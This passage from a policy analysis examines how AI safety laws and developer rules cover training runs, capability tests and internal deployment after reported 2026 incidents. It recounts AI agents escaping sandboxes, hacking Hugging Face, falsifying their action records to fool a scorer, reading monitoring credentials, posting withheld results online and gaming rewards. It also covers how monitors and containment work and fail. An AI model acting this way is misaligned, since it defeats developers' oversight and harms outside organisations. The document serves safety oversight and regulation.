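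This is a reasonable defence of a first law, provided the evidence arrives. The Carnegie report itself says California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state can't learn much about escapes during testing if developers don't have to report them.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the July incident?

California said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's text largely supports that answer. Under most of its definition, an incident is reportable only if it causes severe harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that implies more than 50 people dead or seriously injured,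 or more than $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but there is no report that anyone was hurt. The law counts damage to intangible property, so stolen code and data could contribute to the total, but four private code repositories and access to 41 servers fall far short of $1 billion of damage.

The last branch of the definition requires no injury or damage. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is useful because safety researchers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them, and they would run fewer of these tests if they had to report every deception to the state.

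The exception may not cover ExploitGym, because that test measured hacking ability, not deception of the developer. If "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, the exception does not apply. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test run with lowered refusals naturally encourages a model to get around any barrier. The narrower reading fits the words better, because under the broader one the exception would cover almost anything a model did during a hacking test. Under either reading, the exception would not cover the messages in May, because agents left them during training.

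OpenAI would have better arguments about the rest of the definition. Some agents altered records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer, but the scorer may not be one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", because it measures whether an agent has solved its task and doesn't restrain the agent. The agents also read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, which would be stronger evidence if they had used them to keep the monitors from seeing what they did.

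The state would also have to show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. A court could find that agents created this risk by evading control and carrying out cyberattacks without supervision, since the law names both kinds of conduct, or it could decide that the breach was far too small. The state's conclusion seems more likely than not to be right, but it also depends on Internal Model 1 having been a frontier model. OpenAI has described the model as comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, but a court would need to know how many operations its training used.

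New York will use the same definition, so it would be just as doubtful that the incident qualifies there. If it did qualify, the reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew enough to have to report it. The table shows the latest reporting date for three possible starting points, assuming New York's law had already been in force and the EU rules had applied.

| What starts the clock | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (2 to 15 days, by severity) |
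|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace an alert to agents using the message board | 12 July | 30 June | 29 June to 12 July |
| 4 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 19 July | 7 July | 6 to 19 July |
| 20 July: investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 22 July to 4 August |

If the deadlines ran from 20 July, none would have made OpenAI act sooner, because it disclosed its role publicly the next day. Starting them on 27 June could have made a large difference. New York's report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and California's by 12 July, a day after. But a short deadline is of little use if the early warnings are not reportable. On 27 June the agents had not yet broken into another company, and what staff knew then was even further from the legal definition of a reportable incident than what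 happened later.

A regulator would also have to establish what "the developer" knew. One OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. If one team's knowledge counts as the company's, New York's reasonable-belief test gives developers a strong reason to pass warnings up quickly. If it doesn't, a poorly organised company gets more time to report.

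Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it later reviewed old test runs, which shows another weakness in these laws. California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's runs from when the developer concludes that one occurred or has learned enough to conclude it. Neither deadline starts running while the developer is unaware of the intrusion, and neither law directly requires the developer to monitor its tests.

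The intrusion into Hugging Face fits the EU Code's description of a reportable incident much more easily than California's. Kwon and Casper report that the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the company never releases the model involved. The obstacle is again scope. Internal Model 1 was an American research model being trained and tested, so OpenAI could invoke the exemption in Article 2(8), and the few staff who used it may not have been in the EU.

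GPT‑5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is a commercial model. If it was on the EU market by then, the Code's lifecycle duties could have covered its behaviour in an internal test. A company that had signed the Code might then have had to report Sol's actions but not those of Internal Model 1, which did more of the damage.

OpenAI could have violated SB 53 even if it had nothing to report. If it promised in its published framework to carry out monitoring or respond to alerts, and failed to do so in June and July, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The outcome would depend on how specific the promises were.

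### Proposals to close the gaps

According to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. This is part of why the July incident fell outside the law. The narrower definition spares the state many reports on minor faults, but it also excludes near misses, which a regulator could learn from before anyone is hurt.

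OpenAI has since asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, and it would require developers to look for intrusions they might otherwise miss. However, it might not cover an agent that broke out of its sandbox without threatening another organisation's confidential information.

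On 18 September, Newsom ordered a broader review, telling two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies were to advise on how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hackings like those of the summer, and on independent checks of companies' frameworks. He suggested that he might call a special legislative session on the subject. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that he signed two bills the same month that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them. However, an audit for compliance with state law can only test a developer against the duties in that law.

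SB 53's update process is unlikely to solve the problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to address it separately.

New York may be able to act faster because its new office can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could, for example, try to require developers to report when a model escapes a sandbox without causing injury. A developer might object that the legislature has already defined which incidents are reportable and that the office can only ask for more information about those. The Act does not clearly settle this.

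## What would rules for training runs and capability tests have to require?

A rule on training and testing would set conditions for a developer to meet before starting, whereas an incident report reaches the state after something has gone wrong. California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to have security protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such conditions.

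Since the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted many of the safeguards that a new rule could require. Their accounts are good evidence that a large developer can adopt them, and give some idea of the cost. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because almost all of it comes from the companies themselves and covers only a few months.

### Which runs are covered?

A developer has to know before a run begins whether the rule applies to it. Computing power is the easiest trigger to use because the company plans and pays for it in advance, and SB 53 already sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Spending is another possible trigger, and SB 1047 combined the two by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Auditors can check spending from invoices, but as chips become cheaper, the cost of an equally powerful model can fall below a fixed threshold.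 A fixed computing threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more companies as more of them can afford to reach it.

Neither number measures what a model can do. OpenAI's internal rules come closer. In August it began to require monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This works inside OpenAI because its researchers can compare a new model directly with GPT‑5.6 Sol, but a regulator would need a measure that works for every developer.

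Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other tests. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site that relays reporting by TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those improvements is a serious weakness because the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on an enormous amount of reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity figures that OpenAI has published, since they come from its internal code.

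The most workable rule would probably use computing power to determine which runs it covers and capability to set how strict the conditions are. The regulator could then correct a poor capability measure without changing which companies are covered.

The rule should also depend on what the model is doing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. A regulator could similarly apply the full set of duties from when the model first runs code. During pretraining, the developer would mainly have to protect the weights and plan for later stages.

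The regulator would have to list the covered activities, including work on research models that the company never plans to release, work on helpful-only variants, and tests that contractors run. Safeguards designed for one activity can easily fail to cover another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced bioweapons classifiers for its released models in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

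### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI already had a policy that applied during training. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not release it without sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". For hacking, the Critical level includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

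On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened its internal security before it had finished testing. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused.

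A regulator could usefully copy the decision to act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. If the duty began only when a test proved that a model was dangerous, the developer would have a reason to test slowly, and the model would stay under weaker safeguards in the meantime. Acting earlier would cause some false alarms, though Astra was not one, since OpenAI later confirmed its Critical rating.

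The Critical level is too high to be the main trigger for containment. Internal Model 1 broke into Hugging Face without reaching that level, at which the framework calls for safeguards during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, and it took no part in the attack. One reason is that the Critical level concerns well-defended targets, and an agent can harm a poorly defended one with much less skill. OpenAI's later monitoring requirement starts at the level of Sol, which is a better threshold.

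Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A legal rule would have to set minimum safeguards that the leadership could not waive.

### Tests at set points

The safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* typically provide for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. A regulator would have to define "during training". OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set the testing interval at every doubling of effective training compute, a measure that also counts improvements in method. That interval suits pretraining, where a model's ability tends to grow with computing power.

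In reinforcement learning, a model can develop unwanted behavior within days. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had begun during training to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add too many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behavior appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks. A rule for reinforcement learning could therefore set a maximum number of days between tests and require the developer to keep checkpoints it can return to. It could also require a test before the model gets a new tool.

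The tests would have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it is able to do. After its incidents, Anthropic added a hacking exercise with a deliberate misconfiguration and no solution within the permitted limits, to test whether the model stops or exceeds them. OpenAI recommends that developers also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Tracking this recognition is sensible because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

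Inspecting the training tasks may matter as much as testing the model. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and let each faulty task back only after someone had fixed it.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that supports such a requirement. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI has not reported a similar comparison for Internal Model 1.

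The experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, so it doesn't show whether 1 per cent of flawed tasks is tolerable. It does justify requiring developers to review tasks before use and remove those that reward cheating. The regulator would also need to specify who may overrule a warning, because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Impossible tasks need a separate rule, since they dominated the agents' discussions in July. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle. Developers will still want to use some unsolved problems, because those reveal the most about a very capable model. For these problems, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which gives the agent an acceptable way to finish without solving the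 task.

### Isolation that fits the expected ability

A regulator should define the result that isolation must achieve and leave the design to the developer, because a detailed specification would soon be out of date. A good candidate from OpenAI's August requirements is that no single failure, whether in the sandbox or in a supporting service, should be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. This standard would have ruled out the arrangement that agents exploited in July, in which the package service they could use from their sandboxes was itself connected to the internet.

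OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach for now. Anthropic also runs hacking tests without it by default. It wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which should catch a misunderstanding like the one behind its own incidents. For the few tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted targets. A rule could make that ability a condition for exempting a test from isolation.

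The rules would also have to make developers prove that the isolation works. The Chinese site IT Home reports that on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced its stricter requirements, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in network settings. The incident shows that a regulator can't rely on a description of the controls, though OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting the requirements in place, so the finished system may still prove adequate.

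OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes the most demanding test of containment so far. The company had its strongest models attack its own containment, using a lot of computing power. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. OpenAI can repair each of these weaknesses before a model finds it during a training run, but the number discovered suggests that others remain.

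The strictness of the rules should depend on what the developer expects the model to be able to do by the next test, because results from the last checkpoint go out of date once training resumes. Under OpenAI's August rules, the strictest level applied to Astra, to models specialised in hacking and to all other hacking-related work. Including the other work is wise because a hacking test can prompt even a less capable model to look for weaknesses.

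### Monitoring

In OpenAI's monitoring system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which analyse the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models, though it says the figure varies a lot between jobs.

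In Anthropic's own tests, when a classifier detects a model aggressively probing the test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocks stop some harmless work, but this matters little if the developer can restart the task.

A rule would have to define which activities need monitoring, how quickly an alert must follow and how much the system may miss. A general duty to monitor would have changed nothing in July, because OpenAI already had monitors. A duty to monitor every training run and test with tools would have covered ExploitGym. Anthropic's intrusions also support a broad list. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

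Nobody has a complete list of the incidents a monitor should have found, so it is hard to establish how many it misses. A regulator could require developers to test the monitor on known cases, such as the July transcripts, and on new ones planted without the monitoring team's knowledge. The new cases are the better test because a company can tune its monitor to recognise the old ones.

Using monitoring to train the model is also risky. If training punishes every suspicious thought, the model may learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning and act on them anyway. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automatic graders. Anthropic modified its classifier for training so that models would have less incentive to evade it. It had earlier found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the models' reasoning. A rule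 requiring developers to train away whatever their monitors caught could therefore produce models that reveal fewer suspicious thoughts but are no safer.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and in July some agents altered theirs. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts in a form that nobody can edit. This would be one of the easiest requirements to write into law, and it would help investigators even if every other safeguard failed.

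### Protecting the weights

The duty to protect weights should begin with the first capable checkpoint, because a thief could steal that checkpoint without waiting for the finished model. The regulator would have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to resist. A company can keep out ordinary criminals at a reasonable cost, but a foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out.

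Several measures are feasible, since Anthropic has already taken them. In spring 2026 it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The case for this part of the rule still rests on argument. However, blocking outgoing traffic would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out as well as a person trying to steal the weights.

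### Stopping a run and starting it again

The developer needs the technical means to stop a run at once, and someone on duty needs permission to use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every job in which a research model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and also if the system itself fails. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

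Deciding to halt an activity usually takes much longer than halting it. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 27 June, and the system had rated the alert serious enough, staff would have had to stop the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers.

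With 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to decide, up to an hour could pass between detection and a decision. That would have been quick enough in July if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. A faster attack would require an automatic response. By November, OpenAI had one for the clearest case, in which work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

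Stopping is only the first step in responding to an incident. A rule should also require the developer to preserve the evidence before repairing anything, and to search for related warnings from other teams. The message board that OpenAI wiped in early July might have shown its leaders how serious the problem was. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can approve a restart. It also quarantined Internal Model 1's weights, which keeps a suspect model available for study without letting it act.

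Rules should cover the conditions for resuming a training run or test in as much detail as the power to stop one. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only about a day after its tests resumed, so closing the known routes is not enough. A developer should have to explain why a model misbehaved, repair the cause, and attack the repaired system to show that the behaviour no longer succeeds. If it can't find the cause, it could still resume with fewer tools or a weaker model.

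Both companies later restarted their work gradually. OpenAI examined its paused jobs one by one and moved safety research to the new environments first. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed until people could review them by hand. These are reasonable models for a rule, although the escape on 20 September shows that a careful restart can still fail.

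### A safety case for a training run

A regulator could ask for all these elements as a checklist, but a company can complete every item and still have a dangerous run, for example because two safeguards depend on the same faulty service. A safety case is meant to deal with this problem. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough to go ahead.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note their long history in safety-critical industries. A model in training is less settled than the systems they describe because it keeps changing, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training and fine-tuning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went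 further, arguing that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The developer would first define the run, including the starting checkpoint, the kinds of task, the tools and the planned length. It would then state what has to be true for the run to be safe, give evidence for each claim and list the reasons the evidence might mislead. A reviewer would approve the run, refuse it or set limits. The approval would lapse if something important changed, such as the model gaining a new tool.

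Suppose a company wants to train a coding model for two more weeks and claims that the agents cannot reach the internet. Its evidence is that the latest checkpoint spent several days trying to escape, under supervision, and failed. But two more weeks of training may produce a model that finds a way out that the checkpoint missed. The reviewer could approve three days of training, after which the company must repeat the escape test.

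Apollo Research is due to examine four claims at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A checklist would probably not show that the last claim supports the third. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record from internal use would prove much less.

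The people who write a safety case want the training run or test to go ahead, so they may choose favourable evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. The regulator would at least have to define how much risk is acceptable, require developers to submit unfavourable results, and decide who checks the argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft makers can draw on decades of flights, whereas a frontier developer may be arguing about abilities that no earlier model had.

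OpenAI's commitments on training also have little legal force for now. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies its risk assessments to released models. It extends them to internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but it would probably find it much harder to enforce the September guidelines, which appeared as a blog post and cover only reinforcement learning.

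### Judging a run before its result is known

The main difficulty for any such rule is that someone has to judge the risks of a training run before the model exists. Small experiments help, but the larger run can produce new abilities and behaviors. Good tests of the finished model can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had not captured.

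A regulator can reduce the problem by approving a run in short segments. The regulator would base each approval on the latest checkpoint and assume that the model will improve by some margin before the next one. If the model improves by more than that, the run stops until the developer has tested the model again. The developer then only has to predict the next few days or weeks of training, rather than the final model. But frequent stops are expensive, and nobody has yet published good evidence on how large the margin should be.

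More segments also mean more tests, which create their own risks. To make escape tests safer, Anthropic advises its outside testers to run them in two stages. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration without acting. It then tries to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI recommends a safety analysis before developers use a new checkpoint to attack their own defences.

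Simulated targets remove most of the danger but make the result less certain, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did with the internet. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model that it should not access the internet, not that it has no access. That instruction still applies if a misconfigured network gives the model access.

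Biologists have long had to decide whether to approve experiments with uncertain results. In the United States, guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cover genetic engineering at institutions that receive NIH funding for such work. For many experiments, a scientist has to submit a plan to the institution's biosafety committee and wait for approval. The committee has at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution, and it confirms which of four levels of containment the laboratory must use. To judge the risk of a modified organism, the scientist starts with the risk of its parent and considers how the change might increase it.

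Much of this carries over to AI. A developer could treat the last checkpoint as the parent, predict how further training will change it, and isolate the new model accordingly. A committee could approve the plan before the run begins and require a new application if the plan changes. The internal groups that now make these decisions at AI companies would benefit from outside members.

The comparison with containing a dangerous virus fails in several ways. An AI agent can look for flaws in its containment, which a virus can't do, and further training may make the agent better at finding them. Containment that was adequate may therefore become too weak within days, even if nothing about it has changed. Frontier developers also usually want to make their models more capable in every respect, whereas most biologists aren't trying to do this with the organisms they study.

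Biosafety committees usually review one defined experiment at a time. A frontier training run uses so many tasks, and changes them so often, that Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up even with automated help. A committee that met once a month could not approve each task, but it could approve limits on how the tasks may change, such as which tools an agent may use, which systems it can reach and how long it may train before the next test.

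## When should an unreleased model be allowed into the company's daily work?

A committee that approves a training run decides what a model may do inside a sandbox. When the developer later wants to use the model's work outside the sandbox, an engineer gives the model an account that lets it read and change the company's code, search internal data and start jobs on the computers that train other models. The model needs at least some of this access to be useful for the job.

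Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff use the model for practical work, safety depends more on the model's own behavior and on limits in the surrounding software. A law could also require a review before internal deployment. State laws that refer to "extensive" internal use don't define the term, so the law should tie the review to an event that leaves a record, such as the first time a model receives credentials for the company's code.

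Mistakes in daily work can also last longer than mistakes in a test. If a model adds a subtle flaw to the software that trains its successor, the flaw remains after staff switch the model off. Developers already use models for this work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose early versions helped staff improve the training of later ones, and researchers also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. A model that writes security-critical code or analyses safety test results is working on the controls that are supposed to restrain it, and *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* says that companies use unreleased models for both tasks.

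There is little public evidence so far of harm from using unreleased models in a company's daily work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the nearest case. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model known for its mathematics. OpenAI had told the model to keep some benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. A benchmark is a test, though, so the case is weak evidence of how models behave when they help with ordinary engineering.

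### Apollo Research's review before internal use

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research in 2025, recommended that companies review a model before their own staff start using it. The company would test whether the model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and add safeguards suited to the results. A written policy would then set out who may use the model and for what. Access would be tiered by need, and the highest tiers might require a security clearance.

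Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise these decisions and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also agree emergency procedures with the government in case these measures failed.

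OpenAI has since adopted measures similar to part of Apollo's plan. The leadership group and board committee responsible for its safety framework may also review a model's move to the next stage, and the company says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Apollo's proposed system card would be a larger change, because it would inform officials about a model before staff started working with it, while California now receives summaries of internal risk every three months.

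Stix and colleagues address their advice to companies and suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for openness about internal systems. Those incentives might persuade a company to share a system card, but they would be less help to an internal reviewer who wants two more weeks of tests while several hundred engineers wait for a better tool. The five headline recommendations set no minimum length for the review, so the reviewer would have to persuade the company to allow more time in each case.

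### A fixed wait

A November 2026 proposal on the discussion site LessWrong would set a fixed wait before developers could use a new model in their daily work. They would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, and for the next 10 days they could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait could rise later, perhaps to 90 days.

A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. The auditor can't reconstruct the weights from the string, so filing it doesn't create another copy of the model for someone to steal. If the auditor later wants to check whether the model engineers are using has completed its waiting period, the company can recompute the fingerprint in front of the auditor, who compares it with the one in the register.

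Anthropic announced a similar wait on 30 November. The company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on upcoming models during the first 14 days after training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in general and said Anthropic might lengthen its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic exempts safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait and let a qualified agency extend it.

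Anthropic's rule is narrower than the LessWrong proposal. An engineer who maintains Anthropic's billing software could use a new model on the first day under Anthropic's rule, because billing has nothing to do with future models, but she would have to wait under the LessWrong proposal.

Suppose a developer saves a new checkpoint on 1 March 2027. The table gives the dates that would follow under the shortest and longest periods in that proposal. The date for outside test results is based on testers working as fast as METR did on GPT-5 in 2025.

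| Date in 2027 | With a 10-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer files the fingerprint and starts safety tests | The same |
| 5 March | Attackers enter the company's network, and the auditor grants an emergency exception for 72 hours | The same |
| 8 March | The exception ends, and only safety testing may continue | The same |
| 11 March | Engineers may use the checkpoint | Only safety testing |
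| 15 March | The developer files a newer checkpoint, which must wait until 25 March | The newer checkpoint must wait until 13 June |
| 23 March | Outside testers give their first results, 12 days after engineers could start using the checkpoint | Outside testers give their first results, with 68 days left |
| 30 May | Engineers have probably moved on to a newer checkpoint | Engineers may use the checkpoint |

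The emergency exception needs tight limits. In this example, the security team thinks the new checkpoint can work out how the attackers got in faster than older models can. The auditor lets six named people use it on that one problem and requires complete logs. The waiting period continues in the meantime, and the company must report afterwards what the model did. A rival's product launch would not count as an emergency.

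Even so, the exception lets a model that has been tested for four days into a network under attack, when staff would find it hardest to tell the model's misbehaviour from the intruders'. A longer waiting period would make this problem worse, because more emergencies would fall within 90 days than within 10, and the company would have more reason to ask for the exception if its approved models were further behind the new one.

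A 10-day review would be ten times as long as the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before opening it to staff, but still short by the standards of outside testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. A developer could run its automated tests and investigate the obvious problems in 10 days, but its engineers would start using the model before an outside team had finished testing it.

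### Which harms would a wait reduce?

Neither the 10-day nor the 90-day version of the rule would by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The rule permits training, and the agents' unauthorised messages began in a training run. It also permits safety testing, and the agents attacked during a test of hacking ability. Even if OpenAI had registered every checkpoint of Internal Model 1 and kept the model away from all its engineers, it could still have run ExploitGym in July with the monitors off.

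A waiting period might even lead to more such tests, because the developer would want to finish them before it ended. It would therefore need to be combined with the rules on isolation and monitoring that apply to the tests.

A waiting period before internal use helps most against sabotage of AI research. It keeps a new model away from its successor's code and training data while staff check for signs that it would tamper with them. It also slows hidden acceleration a little, because the company can't immediately use a better model to build the next one. Fewer insiders can misuse the model during the wait, although testers still have access, often to the versions with the fewest safeguards. The wait reduces the danger of a model acting outside its task only for work on the company's own systems. It doesn't affect the risk of theft, because the weights are on the servers from the first day.

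### Only models that are nine months old

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a much longer delay for a narrower activity. A company could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier. The group's best guess is nine months. Staff could use newer models for other work, and customers could use them for anything the company allowed.

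Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, while it was still training the model. Under a nine-month lag, its researchers could not have used the model to help build others until late November at the earliest, more than seven months after the company's partners got it in April. AI Futures Project wants outsiders to have a model before the company's researchers use it this way, the reverse of the usual order, so that society has time to see what the model can do before it speeds up the development of the next.

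Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that three to nine months of public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a developer's research tools and training systems. He is right about that danger, because customers never give the model such access. They might still discover other faults, and a nine-month-old model may be less able than a newer one to sabotage research unnoticed. AI Futures Project relies partly on this second point, arguing that the lag delays the point at which models can secretly align their successors to themselves.

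Age is a crude measure of trustworthiness, though. If researchers catch an old model tampering with training data, they should stop using it, but the rule would still allow it. The rule could also stop them from using a newer model in which the fault had been corrected. AI Futures Project accepts that a well-run system of outside risk assessment would be better than a lag, since assessors could demand the withdrawal of a particular model, but expects such a system to be harder to set up and easier for companies or a hostile government to manipulate.

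A nine-month lag in force in July 2026 would have allowed OpenAI to train its research models as it did. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing from the lag, which would have allowed the ExploitGym test too. Without that exemption, officials might have been able to treat the test as AI research and forbid it. But a developer that can't test a new model for nine months can't tell anyone how dangerous it is, and customers might be using it by then.

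### What counts as safety testing?

It is easy to tell a safety test, such as asking a model to attack a copy of the sandbox, from capabilities work, such as asking it to design a faster training method. It is harder to classify a case where a safety researcher has the new checkpoint write better reinforcement learning graders that don't reward cheating. This makes the next model safer, but probably also more capable, because the rewards are more accurate.

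Purpose is hard to check in such cases, so a regulator could instead restrict where the output goes. During the waiting period, the rule could allow a checkpoint's output in test reports but not in the company's software, its training data or another model's training. An auditor could verify much of this from access records. However, the company would lose some real safety work, including the use of its best model to monitor the others. Anthropic's exemption for safety work avoids that loss but lets the company decide what counts as safety work.

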